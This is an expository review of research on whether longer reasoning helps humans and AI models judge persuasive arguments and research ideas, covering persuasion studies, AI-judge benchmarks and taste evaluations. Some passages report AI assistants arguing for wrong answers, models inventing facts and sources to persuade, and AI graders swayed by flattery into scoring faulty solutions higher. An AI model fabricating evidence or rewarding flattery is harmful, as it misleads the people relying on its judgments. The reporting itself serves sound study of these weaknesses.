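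In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory exam before graduation. Some students heard that the exam might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years, after they had left. The arguments used either data or anecdotes and opinions, and came from either a national commission on education or a high-school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to their source.

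Other experiments used distraction or a personal stake to change how much students thought about an argument. When Petty, Wells and Brock distracted students in 1976, weak arguments became more persuasive and strong ones less so. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo found that nine arguments persuaded students with no personal stake more than three did, even when the arguments were weak. Students with a personal stake were no more persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three.

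The researchers classed arguments as strong if they mostly provoked favourable thoughts when tried out on other students. People who thought more seemed better at telling these arguments from weak ones. The experiments therefore show that thinking brings people's opinions closer to those of other people who have thought about the arguments, but not that the strong arguments were sound.

The effect may also be smaller than the early studies suggested. A 1983 experiment found that argument quality mattered more to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. A large replication project failed to find this in 2016. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then found it again with a revised procedure. Ebersole and colleagues repeated the revised test with 1,219 people at nine sites and found a much smaller effect.

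### When prior attitudes bias the thinking

Petty and Cacioppo expected careful thought to be biased when people already hold a strong attitude and know enough to defend it, or when they feel someone is trying to manipulate them. In a 1979 experiment, they warned some students that a message was designed to persuade them. The warning made students more resistant, but only when the topic affected them personally. These students had the most reason to think about the message, and they used their thinking to argue against it.

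Prior beliefs can also distort judgments of logic. Many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, because the conclusion is true. The same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. Psychologists call this error belief bias. Checking the form of the argument corrects the error, but people have little reason to check an argument whose conclusion they already believe. Kahan and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their results on gun control.

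So thinking longer should help most when people have no firm opinion yet and know enough to evaluate the arguments. If they start with a strong opinion, thinking longer may mostly give them reasons to keep it.

### Deliberation and false headlines

Researchers can test the effect of longer reasoning with news headlines, because a headline's accuracy can be checked. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed 1,635 people true and false political headlines. One group first judged each headline's accuracy under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, then reconsidered without either constraint. A separate group judged each headline only once, without constraints.

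After reconsidering, people believed false headlines less and true headlines just as much, so deliberation had made them better at telling the two apart. It did not change how partisan their answers were.

*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Participants rated current headlines on their phones throughout the day, and a seven-second limit made false headlines seem more accurate but did not affect ratings of true ones. But *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection showed more political bias in their ratings. This is weaker evidence about the effect of thinking, because the study did not vary how long anyone thought, and reflective people may also follow politics more closely.

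Deliberation is less reliable when someone is arguing for the wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed tricky questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

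Participants had up to five minutes to discuss each question, but they needed feedback to learn to distrust an assistant that argued for wrong answers. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when people were already confident in their answers. People with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best, although this is a correlation and could reflect greater knowledge.

### Do AI judges predict measured persuasion?

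In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic collected arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects such as the regulation of AI companions. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, changed readers' ratings about as much as arguments by people. The most persuasive arguments came from a prompt that allowed models to make up facts and sources, so an argument can be persuasive without being sound.

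Anthropic also tried using models in place of human readers, measuring how far the models' views shifted after reading the arguments. The results "did not correlate well" with the human ones. The researchers suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. The second explanation would mean that the judge's own reaction was being treated as the audience's.

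Part of the mismatch could also come from the human measurements, because only three people rated each argument. Let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of the arguments' true effects, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of readers' responses to the same argument, and $n$ the number of readers per argument. Even a judge that knew every true effect would have an expected correlation with the measured effects of only

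$$\frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_r^2/n}}.$$

A good judge of persuasiveness could look poor when few people have read each argument. In an invented example where true effects vary by 0.3 points and readers' responses by 1 point, the best possible correlation is 0.46 with three readers per argument and 0.87 with 36.

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used 833 political debates from a website whose users voted on which side had argued more convincingly. GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 60.5% of debates, and individual voters matched it in 60.7%, so GPT-4 had apparently reached the limit set by how much voters agree with each other. The other three models scored between 24.9% and 42.7%. Random guessing would score 33.3%, because a tie was also a possible answer.

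However, these votes record which side people found convincing, and *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that improving people's view of a message doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. Rescala and colleagues also asked the models which side each voter would agree with after the debate. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for paid human volunteers. But the side a voter agrees with after a debate depends heavily on their view before it, so this test doesn't isolate persuasion either.

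Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a better record of persuasion. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a symbol to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned the symbol. Eight models read each reply on its own and judged whether it would change the poster's view.

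The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, was right 53.9% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, which suggests a shared bias. If so, combining their verdicts wouldn't help much.

Some of the bias arises because the models weigh features of an argument differently than people do. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced vocabulary that was not in their post, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post's wording. Confident language helped persuade posters but made no clear difference to the models' judgments. The models also responded less than posters did to purely emotional appeals, although only about 60 replies relied on emotion alone.

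People may do no better than these low scores. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which political professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance. If near-chance accuracy is the agreement ceiling for persuasion, 58.9% may be a respectable score. The result also means that experience and a few hours' thought are poor substitutes for measuring a message's effect.

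Judging persuasiveness is hard partly because large experiments disagree about what persuades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training and prompting methods made chatbots more persuasive by having them supply more information, but also made them less accurate. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), however, conversations in which the model cited named evidence and numbers moved people no more than other conversations, and an argumentative style was associated with smaller shifts in opinion. The second paper's results are only correlations, and models may argue more with people who are already resisting. Still, a judge could plausibly explain either paper's findings before seeing any data.

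### Imagining a reader or predicting one

In the ChangeMyView results above, the models played the poster and said whether the reply had changed their mind. The researchers then asked the same models to predict, as outside observers, whether the reply had changed the poster's mind.

All eight models were harder to convince as observers than when they played the poster. As the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones. As an observer, it accepted 24% and 17%. It went from being too easily convinced to being too sceptical, but its accuracy barely changed, from 54.4% to 53.2%. A judge can therefore change many of its verdicts without getting better at telling which arguments work, and the same could happen if longer reasoning made it more sceptical.

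Asking for a prediction does seem to work better in some settings. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested models on 30 classic social experiments and found that they were better at predicting the direction of an effect than at reproducing it by simulating the participants. A model may have learned in training that an appeal works without behaving like someone who is susceptible to it.

Even a model's own reaction to an argument is hard to learn by asking it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models pairs of conflicting paragraphs and recorded which one their answer followed. When asked directly whether a paragraph was convincing, the models gave replies that had little to do with which paragraphs their answers had followed.

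Data on real readers is a more promising source of improvement. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On experiments that were new to it, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human responses 26% better than before fine-tuning. As with the models that predicted students' grades, the improvement came from information about actual outcomes that the model could not work out on its own.

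### Does more reasoning improve the predictions?

None of these studies varied how much a judge reasoned and then compared its predictions with measured changes of opinion, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Rescala and colleagues came close when they asked models to reason before predicting voters' opinions from their backgrounds and beliefs. GPT-4 improved by 0.6 to 2.6 points and GPT-3.5 fell by 3.5 to 4.0 points. These changes are all small enough to be noise, and the models did this task without reading the debates.

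*PerSo* (2026) tested how well three sizes of Qwen 3.5 understood people in persuasion scenarios, with thinking on and off. On questions about what someone believes, thinking slightly lowered accuracy for every size, from 80.5% to 79.0% for the largest. On questions about intentions, it lowered the middle-sized model's accuracy from 73.75% to 66.5% and the other two models' by less. Results on behaviour were mixed. On another part of the benchmark, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy from 41.0% to 48.75%. *PerSo* concludes that thinking helps when the text is ambiguous and adds little when the answer is stated openly. Predicting how a scene will affect an audience takes more than understanding it, so these results don't settle whether longer reasoning improves judgments of persuasiveness either.

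Much of the human data needed for a direct test already exists. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* reports the effects of 720 messages on ten political issues, measured in an experiment with 25,982 people, or up to 36 readers per message. A judge would see two messages on the same issue, in both orders, and predict which one moved readers more. Its reasoning budget would be set at, say, zero, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. The test would also include a majority vote of short attempts that used the same total computation as the longest chain.

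Experimenters should also ask the judge separately whether each message is sound and whether the judge finds it convincing. The separate answers would show if longer reasoning made the judge better at spotting false claims but no better at predicting how readers respond. At least some of the messages should be new, so that the judge can't have seen the results in training.

Detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 60% would take about 1,500 independent pairs at each reasoning budget if the judge's verdicts at different budgets were unrelated, and fewer if they were similar. The messages must also differ enough in persuasiveness, and the 720 messages may not be ideal because the strongest models' messages were barely more persuasive than those of much smaller ones.

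Researchers also need to check thinking budgets against how much a model actually writes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking modes in five models and found that average thinking length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen 3.5. Thinking hardly changed how much the models agreed with one another on moral verdicts, but Claude's thinking was too short to show much about what long reasoning would do.

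### Rhetoric on questions with known answers

When a question has a known answer, being persuaded of a wrong one is a factual error. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked 14 AI judges to score faulty solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5. They then added remarks irrelevant to the mathematics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and asked for new scores. Some judges gave higher scores, by up to 8% for GPT-3.5 on one set of problems.

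The paper describes every judge as vulnerable, but rhetoric raised GPT-4o's scores in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set, and on average its scores fell by about 0.7%. Claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six sets, perhaps because it treated them as a reason to doubt the solution. For most judges, missing the mathematical error was a bigger problem than rhetoric. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, gave the faulty solutions between 3.0 and 3.7 points out of 5 without any rhetoric.

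Asking that judge to reason before scoring tended to increase the effect of rhetoric, because the judge often repeated the persuasive remarks in its justification. The judge was a single model without training in long reasoning, tested on one set of problems. Its behaviour resembles that of DeepSeek R1, which gradually adopted the supposed majority opinion as its own.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave judges an image, a question and an answer with an explanation, and varied only the explanation. Plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much on average as attempts to persuade them. A judge that resists flattery could still accept a wrong answer that comes with a plausible explanation.

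Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found that trained reasoning made models somewhat harder to talk out of correct answers. They selected multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, then had another model argue for a wrong answer. Switching on thinking in the first model reduced the rate at which it adopted the wrong answer by an average of 3.4 points, or 10.4 points when it could also see the other model's thinking. Telling ordinary models to think step by step helped less. This fits the earlier results on AI judges, in which long trained reasoning helped with checkable answers and brief explanations often did not.

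The models still relied heavily on length, one of the peripheral cues that swayed uninvolved students. Arguments persuaded them 46.3% of the time without the persuader's thinking attached and 65.8% of the time with it. Replacing the thinking with meaningless padding of the same length persuaded them 62.3% of the time, and repeating the conclusion persuaded them 70.9% of the time. Content also mattered, because attaching a different model's thinking about the same question reduced the rate to 32.4%, possibly because that thinking contradicted the argument.

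On the multiple-choice questions, Zhao and colleagues tested resistance to persuasion only where the model had already answered correctly, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored perfectly. They also tested claims of opinion, on which models were easier to persuade, but these have no right answer, so it is hard to say whether being persuaded was a mistake. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for AI systems that assist with legal decisions, which should be open to compelling arguments without being impressionable. Measuring that requires good arguments against wrong answers as well as bad arguments against right ones, because thinking could make a model equally more resistant to both without improving its judgment.

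## Judging research ideas

Choosing a research idea means judging whether an experiment can answer its question, which is largely a matter of fact, and how interesting the question is, which depends more on taste. Scientists have to choose before anyone knows how the experiment will turn out. They leave records that can serve as a reference standard, such as the journal that accepted a study, the scores that colleagues gave a proposal, and the results of trying the idea.

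### Predicting a study's journal from its idea

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, judged the quality of research ideas by the journals that published them. They collected articles published after June 2025 in eight social sciences and had a language model reduce each one to a pitch of 120 to 150 words that didn't name the authors or the journal. One pitch was for a study of whether listing video-game skills on a CV hurts an applicant, compared with listing volleyball. Experts had sorted each field's journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and a judge had to name the journal's tier from the pitch alone. Each tier supplied a quarter of the pitches, so guessing would score 25%.

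In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge the same 120 pitches.

| Judge | Management pitches, % correct |
|---|---|
| 11 general-purpose reasoning models, average | 31.1 |
| Individual editors, average | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 models | 38.8 |
| Models trained to reason about tiers | 40.3 |
| Majority vote of the editors | 41.6 |
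| Four models fine-tuned to name the tier directly | 55.0 to 59.2 |

The fine-tuned models were trained on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their tiers. The best of them has 4 billion parameters and took about an hour to train on one graphics processor. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned model's scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

The editors are a weaker benchmark than their job titles suggest. An average of 3.2 editors rated each pitch, and the majority score excludes 31 pitches on which they tied. The median editor spent a little under two minutes on each pitch. A panel of 174 junior researchers did about as well, with a majority score of 40.8%.

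The general-purpose models mostly rated the pitches too highly. Six of the 11 never rated a pitch as limited, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. The high ratings are partly defensible, because the prompt described a limited idea as lacking both novelty and usefulness, and every pitch came from an article that a scholarly journal had accepted.

### Reasoning about the tiers

Gong and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by running GPT-5.5 on all 1,520 pitches in the eight fields. It was right 32.3% of the time with reasoning off and 31.2% with reasoning set to high, a difference of about 18 pitches. Almost half of that difference comes from management, which has only 8% of the pitches. Accuracy there fell from 34.2% to 27.1%. In the other seven fields, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.7 points.

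The scoring may explain some of this. The researchers used the model's most probable label when reasoning was off, but averaged the accuracy of eight randomly sampled answers when it was on. Sampled answers are usually a little less accurate than the most probable one. The safest conclusion is that reasoning made no difference, so it still fails the first test of correction.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about management pitches before naming a tier. These models reached 40.3%, well above the general-purpose average but far below the models trained to answer directly. Gong and colleagues conclude that the judgment is probably tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. On this view, a model should learn it better from examples than from reasoning. They cite Wilson and Schooler's jam study in support.

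However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of training also rewarded different things. The models trained to reason earned 1 point for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. If a model gives all four tiers equal probability, its expected score is 0.40 points for choosing a middle tier and 0.325 for choosing the top or bottom one. The training therefore encouraged these models to choose a middle tier when unsure, but the benchmark gives no credit for a neighbouring tier.

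Another result fits poorly with the explanation that this knowledge is tacit. When the written reasoning pointed to the same tier as the final label, accuracy approached that of the models trained to answer directly. Those pitches may have been easier, but if this knowledge couldn't be put into words at all, accuracy on them should have been lower.

### What the fine-tuned models may have learned

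A fine-tuned model could also succeed by noticing features that go with a tier but have little to do with the idea's quality. The model that wrote the pitches had instructions to keep the authors' terminology and degree of certainty, so a pitch may carry traces of a journal's style. The lowest tier also includes journals that don't really belong to the field. The researchers give the example of tourism journals listed under sociology, which could teach a model to rate any sociology pitch about tourism as limited. They did run checks that excluded such journals.

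Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing out that models without fine-tuning scored close to chance. If surface features revealed the tier, they say, those models should have scored higher. But a model can't use a feature to predict the tier unless it knows which tier the feature goes with, and the training labels supply that information.

Shortening the pitches to 40 to 60 words gives better evidence. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small fine-tuned model, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it relied heavily on the form of the longer pitches. The larger GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had evidently learned something that still helps when the wording changes. That could be taste in ideas or knowledge of which topics the leading journals tend to publish.

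Even someone who judges ideas well could not perfectly predict which journals would publish them. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly done, and a modest idea can reach a leading journal because the data were excellent. The pitches leave out most of the information needed to tell these cases apart. Journals may also undervalue unusual work, and a model trained on their decisions would learn to do the same. Hume might have considered a field's long record of choices closer to a standard of taste than one editor's opinion, but he would have wanted to know how much fashion had influenced those choices.

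### Ranking ideas and drawing boundaries

The general-purpose models looked much better when they only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier. On 300 pairs of management pitches, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast was right 74.0% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3% and GPT-5.2 78.7%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after it, so the three reasoning models had no clear advantage over it here either.

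A simple model shows how much of the failure could come from putting the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Suppose a judge's impression of a pitch is its true tier plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and neighbouring tiers are a distance $\delta$ apart. The judge will correctly order two pitches that are $k$ tiers apart with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

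where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the judge puts its boundaries midway between the tiers, it will get the top and bottom tiers right with probability $\Phi(\delta/2)$ and the middle two with probability $2\Phi(\delta/2)-1$. Its accuracy over all four is then

$$\frac{3\,\Phi(\delta/2)-1}{2}.$$

Half of the 300 pairs came from neighbouring tiers. If two-thirds of the rest were two tiers apart, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score of 84.3% implies a $\delta$ of about 0.97 and an accuracy of 53% at naming tiers. Its actual accuracy was 55.0%, so the $\delta$ model fits it well. GPT-5.2's score of 78.7% implies a $\delta$ of about 0.73 and an accuracy of 46%, but it named only 31.0% of tiers correctly. On these assumptions, misplaced boundaries account for about 15 points of the 24-point gap in accuracy between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, and weaker ranking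 for the other 9.

The editors show the same pattern. Their agreement on exact tiers was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance, but it rose to 0.307 on a measure that counts nearby tiers as partial agreement. They roughly agreed on which ideas were better but disagreed about where each tier began.

So the case for tacit taste is weaker than the gap between 31% and 59% suggests. Much of what the models learned from fine-tuning may have been a convention about how many published ideas deserve each label. Gong and colleagues tried other prompts, including one that named lists of journals, and these did not close the gap. But none of their three prompts told the models that each tier contained a quarter of the pitches.

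Instructions can easily make a model stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling good ideas from bad ones. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether 1,099 machine-learning proposals had sound methods. The proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference, and were labelled sound or unsound using the reviewers' soundness scores. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. A prompt telling them to reject anything not clearly strong cut those figures to 36.2% and 19.9%.

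When sound and unsound proposals count equally, the models averaged 58.9% accuracy with the ordinary prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. The strict prompt reversed a large share of the verdicts without improving average accuracy, but its effect varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 became better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The models wrote a detailed justification before each verdict under both prompts, so a stern justification does not indicate better judgment.

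### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

Comparing pairs avoids the boundary problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 seed questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test never thought of. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set of three, first alone and again after discussing it with a partner.

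The benchmark uses only the 92 pairs for which one researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. The researchers estimate the agreement ceiling at 77% by checking the labels against scores from the two people who had not taken part in that discussion. For the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the labels partly reflect one person's taste.

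Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only one of 19 models to score higher than guessing could easily explain, with 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, with 41%. Fable 5 is also the best example so far of longer reasoning improving a judgment that has no answer key. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it saw one proposal at a time and scored each. No other model improved in both formats.

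This passes the first test of correction, but the evidence is weak. The gain from 48% to 60% is about 11 pairs, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many verdicts changed. If the extra effort changed 25 verdicts, correcting 18 and getting 7 newly wrong, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If it changed 45, that chance would be about 14%. Both formats use the same 92 labels, so the gain in the other format isn't an independent replication. When researchers test 11 models in both formats, one may well improve in both by luck.

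If the improvement is real, it may have depended on the prompt, which included the rubric that the human researchers had used. The rubric explains what separates an experienced researcher's idea from a typical AI one, and without it Fable 5 scored 46%. Longer reasoning may therefore have helped Fable 5 apply criteria that people had supplied, much as a written rubric helped small judges decide which refusals a developer would consider excessive.

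The prompt also asked the models to predict a particular researcher's choice. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgment instead, extra effort generally helped less. A model has more to work out when predicting another person's taste than when giving its own preference. For example, it can work out what the rubric would lead that person to reward.

Adding examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments to the rubric had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often looked for simple rules, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like. In one justification, the model called the researcher a conservative scorer who disliked synthetic data, and compared the new proposals with ones the researcher had marked down. Examples had worked well for predicting students' grades, where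 similar students tend to get similar grades, but two proposals that use the same technique can differ greatly in value.

### Order, seed questions and novelty

Some of the errors came from familiar biases, such as sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average. The models most sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even after the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders. For Fable 5, swapping the order made no more difference than asking the same question twice. But Opus 5 was almost as consistent and scored 51%, so a model can pass the second test of correction and still judge poorly.

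The models also gave too much weight to the seed question. The rubric required judges to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough and to concentrate on the idea. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications were based mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the average gain was about three pairs per model. Fable 5 at maximum effort scored 31% on these pairs with the question visible and 47% with it hidden.

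Going back to the request is usually a good habit, and it probably explains why thinking helped AI judges with the trick questions in RewardBench. In TASTE the same habit leads to mistakes, because the researchers weren't scoring fit with the question, which is easy to check and write about. A judge that reasons for longer can check that fit more thoroughly and become more confident in a wrong verdict.

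Asking the models about separate qualities gave further evidence that they use the wrong weights. The researchers had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' ratings of importance closely matched their own overall choices, with a correlation of 0.75 for Fable 5, but had little to do with the human labels (0.23). The reverse was true of their novelty ratings, and Opus 4.8's correlated at 0.51 with the labels and −0.04 with its own choices.

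Opus 4.8 could therefore identify a quality that the researchers valued, but it didn't use that quality when choosing. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that AI judges agreed about a response's attributes but disagreed about the winner. Opus 4.8 might have beaten its actual score of 55% if it had simply picked the newer proposal. This would need testing on fresh pairs, though, because with so few labels and three qualities to choose from, one of them could look useful by chance.

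### What discussion changed

Discussion is a form of longer deliberation in which a second person can raise objections that the first would not have thought of. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that it works better than thinking alone. The abstract of *TASTE* reports that discussion combined with filtering for strong confidence raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. These figures don't isolate the effect of discussion, because the 53% covers all judgments before discussion and the 68% covers only the most confident ones after it. The table separates the effects of discussion and filtering. It shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other discussion pair.

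| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion, % | Agreement after discussion, % |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All judgments | 53 | 49 |

Agreement across all judgments fell by 4 points, which is small enough to be noise. Agreement among strongly confident judgments rose by 9 points, but each figure behind that rise comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could also be noise.

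If the rise is real, discussion may have taught the researchers when to trust their judgments without correcting the judgments themselves. People who talk a proposal over with a colleague may learn which of their opinions they can defend, and become less confident in the rest. The strong group would then contain more reliable judgments and the other groups fewer, while the total stayed the same, which is roughly what the table shows. Discussion might instead have improved the confident judgments and damaged the others, but that explanation is more complicated.

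Baig and colleagues infer that discussion adds information that averaging does not. They took the judgments researchers were strongly confident in before discussion and averaged each score with the partner's, which left agreement about the same, at 57% compared with 59%. But the 68% comes from judgments researchers were strongly confident in *after* discussion, which are not all the same judgments. A fairer test would follow one fixed set of judgments through the discussion, even if the researchers' confidence changed.

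Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which is surprising because some of the disagreements had causes that a conversation should fix. The researchers recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one person didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. These are factual problems, like a plot twist that a reader missed while skimming and would catch on rereading.

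Most of the other disagreements were harder to settle. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would still succeed in new conditions. In 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. One pair disagreed about a simple first study of whether attacks on a model leave traces. One researcher valued it as a foundation, while the other found it unoriginal. Both kept their rankings after explaining their reasons.

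A misreading resembles the logic puzzles behind Mercier and Sperber's theory because either person can point to the sentence that settles it, but a difference in how they weigh the criteria can't be settled that way. Discussion could also have pulled each pair towards its more forceful member, which would make partners agree more with each other but not with the other pair.

### Ten minutes per proposal

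One objection to the whole comparison is that neither the people nor the models had enough time. Each researcher had 90 minutes for 15 proposals and then 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. That is enough to read 250 words carefully but not to look up earlier work or think through how an experiment might fail. In a separate comparison of human and AI proposals, without discussion or confidence ratings, the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers would have needed both more time and a discussion.

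Real selection meetings can be noisy too. In December 2025 the team secretly included two AI-written proposals in the first round of project selection for an Anthropic research fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written either. The team sees this partly as a sign that the proposals were good and partly as a limitation of quick reviews.

Because of the time limit, the 77% ceiling measures how well researchers agree on their clearest quick judgments. A model that reasoned for hours might disagree with the labels because it had noticed something the researchers missed, and the benchmark would count that as an error. It can therefore show a benefit from longer reasoning only when that reasoning leads to the verdicts people reach in ten minutes.

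Strength on other tasks doesn't seem to carry over to judging research ideas. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored only 51% and 48% here. With 92 pairs, random guessing would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% could be due to chance. If it isn't, Gemini's preferences consistently conflict with the researchers', as o3's seemed to with Chinese stories.

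The age of the labels may also lower newer models' scores. The researchers were told to judge each proposal as if it were 1 February 2026. A model trained on papers from later that year might mark a proposal down because somebody has since carried it out, and the benchmark would count this sensible judgment as an error.

### Predicting what a field will work on

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' research proposals with published papers rather than relying on quick opinions. They gave six models access to the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The proposals matched these papers about 26% as closely as the papers matched one another in the work they cited, and 18% as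 closely in their ideas.

The models found the problems researchers were working on much more often than the specific methods and plans. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals helped a little, but the match levelled off far below the human level. Extra proposals seem to repeat the same leanings, just as extra votes repeat a judge's bias. Several of the models were small and fast, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might do better.

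Fashion partly determines what a field works on, so a proposal that nobody pursued could be an overlooked opportunity. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without telling them which were which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weaker ideas rather than neglected ones. AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a judge who is easily impressed by presentation would be bad at screening them.

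### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

Models do much better when they can try their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems in AI, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model acting as researcher described an experiment in words. A second model, always Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The first model then chose what to try next, and this continued until it had used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours had passed. This setup separated the choice of experiments from programming skill.

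Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem was the baseline. The score compares how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same result. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which corresponds to taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly certain that Opus 5.5 has an advantage, but not how large it is. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

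This seems to contradict TASTE, where the best model trailed the researchers by 17 points, but the tasks are different. In TASTE, a judge has to predict other people's opinions of a plan and can't learn anything new about whether the plan would work. In TasteVal, a researcher who tries a bad idea loses a few hours of computing and finds out that it was bad.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher picks the better of two training methods 60% of the time. If the researcher thinks again but only goes over the same considerations, the figure stays at 60%. Following the result of a quick trial that identifies the better method 80% of the time raises it to 80%, even if the researcher's taste hasn't improved. Following the majority result of three independent trials raises it to about 90%.

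In the weighting model, experiments can correct estimates of how large an advantage is and, over several rounds, of which kinds of advantage lead to success. Reflection can correct estimates of size only when the answer is already in the text or in the model's memory. Almost a quarter of the disagreements between the safety researchers came from different expectations about how techniques would behave. Experiments could settle many of these disagreements, but further discussion mostly could not.

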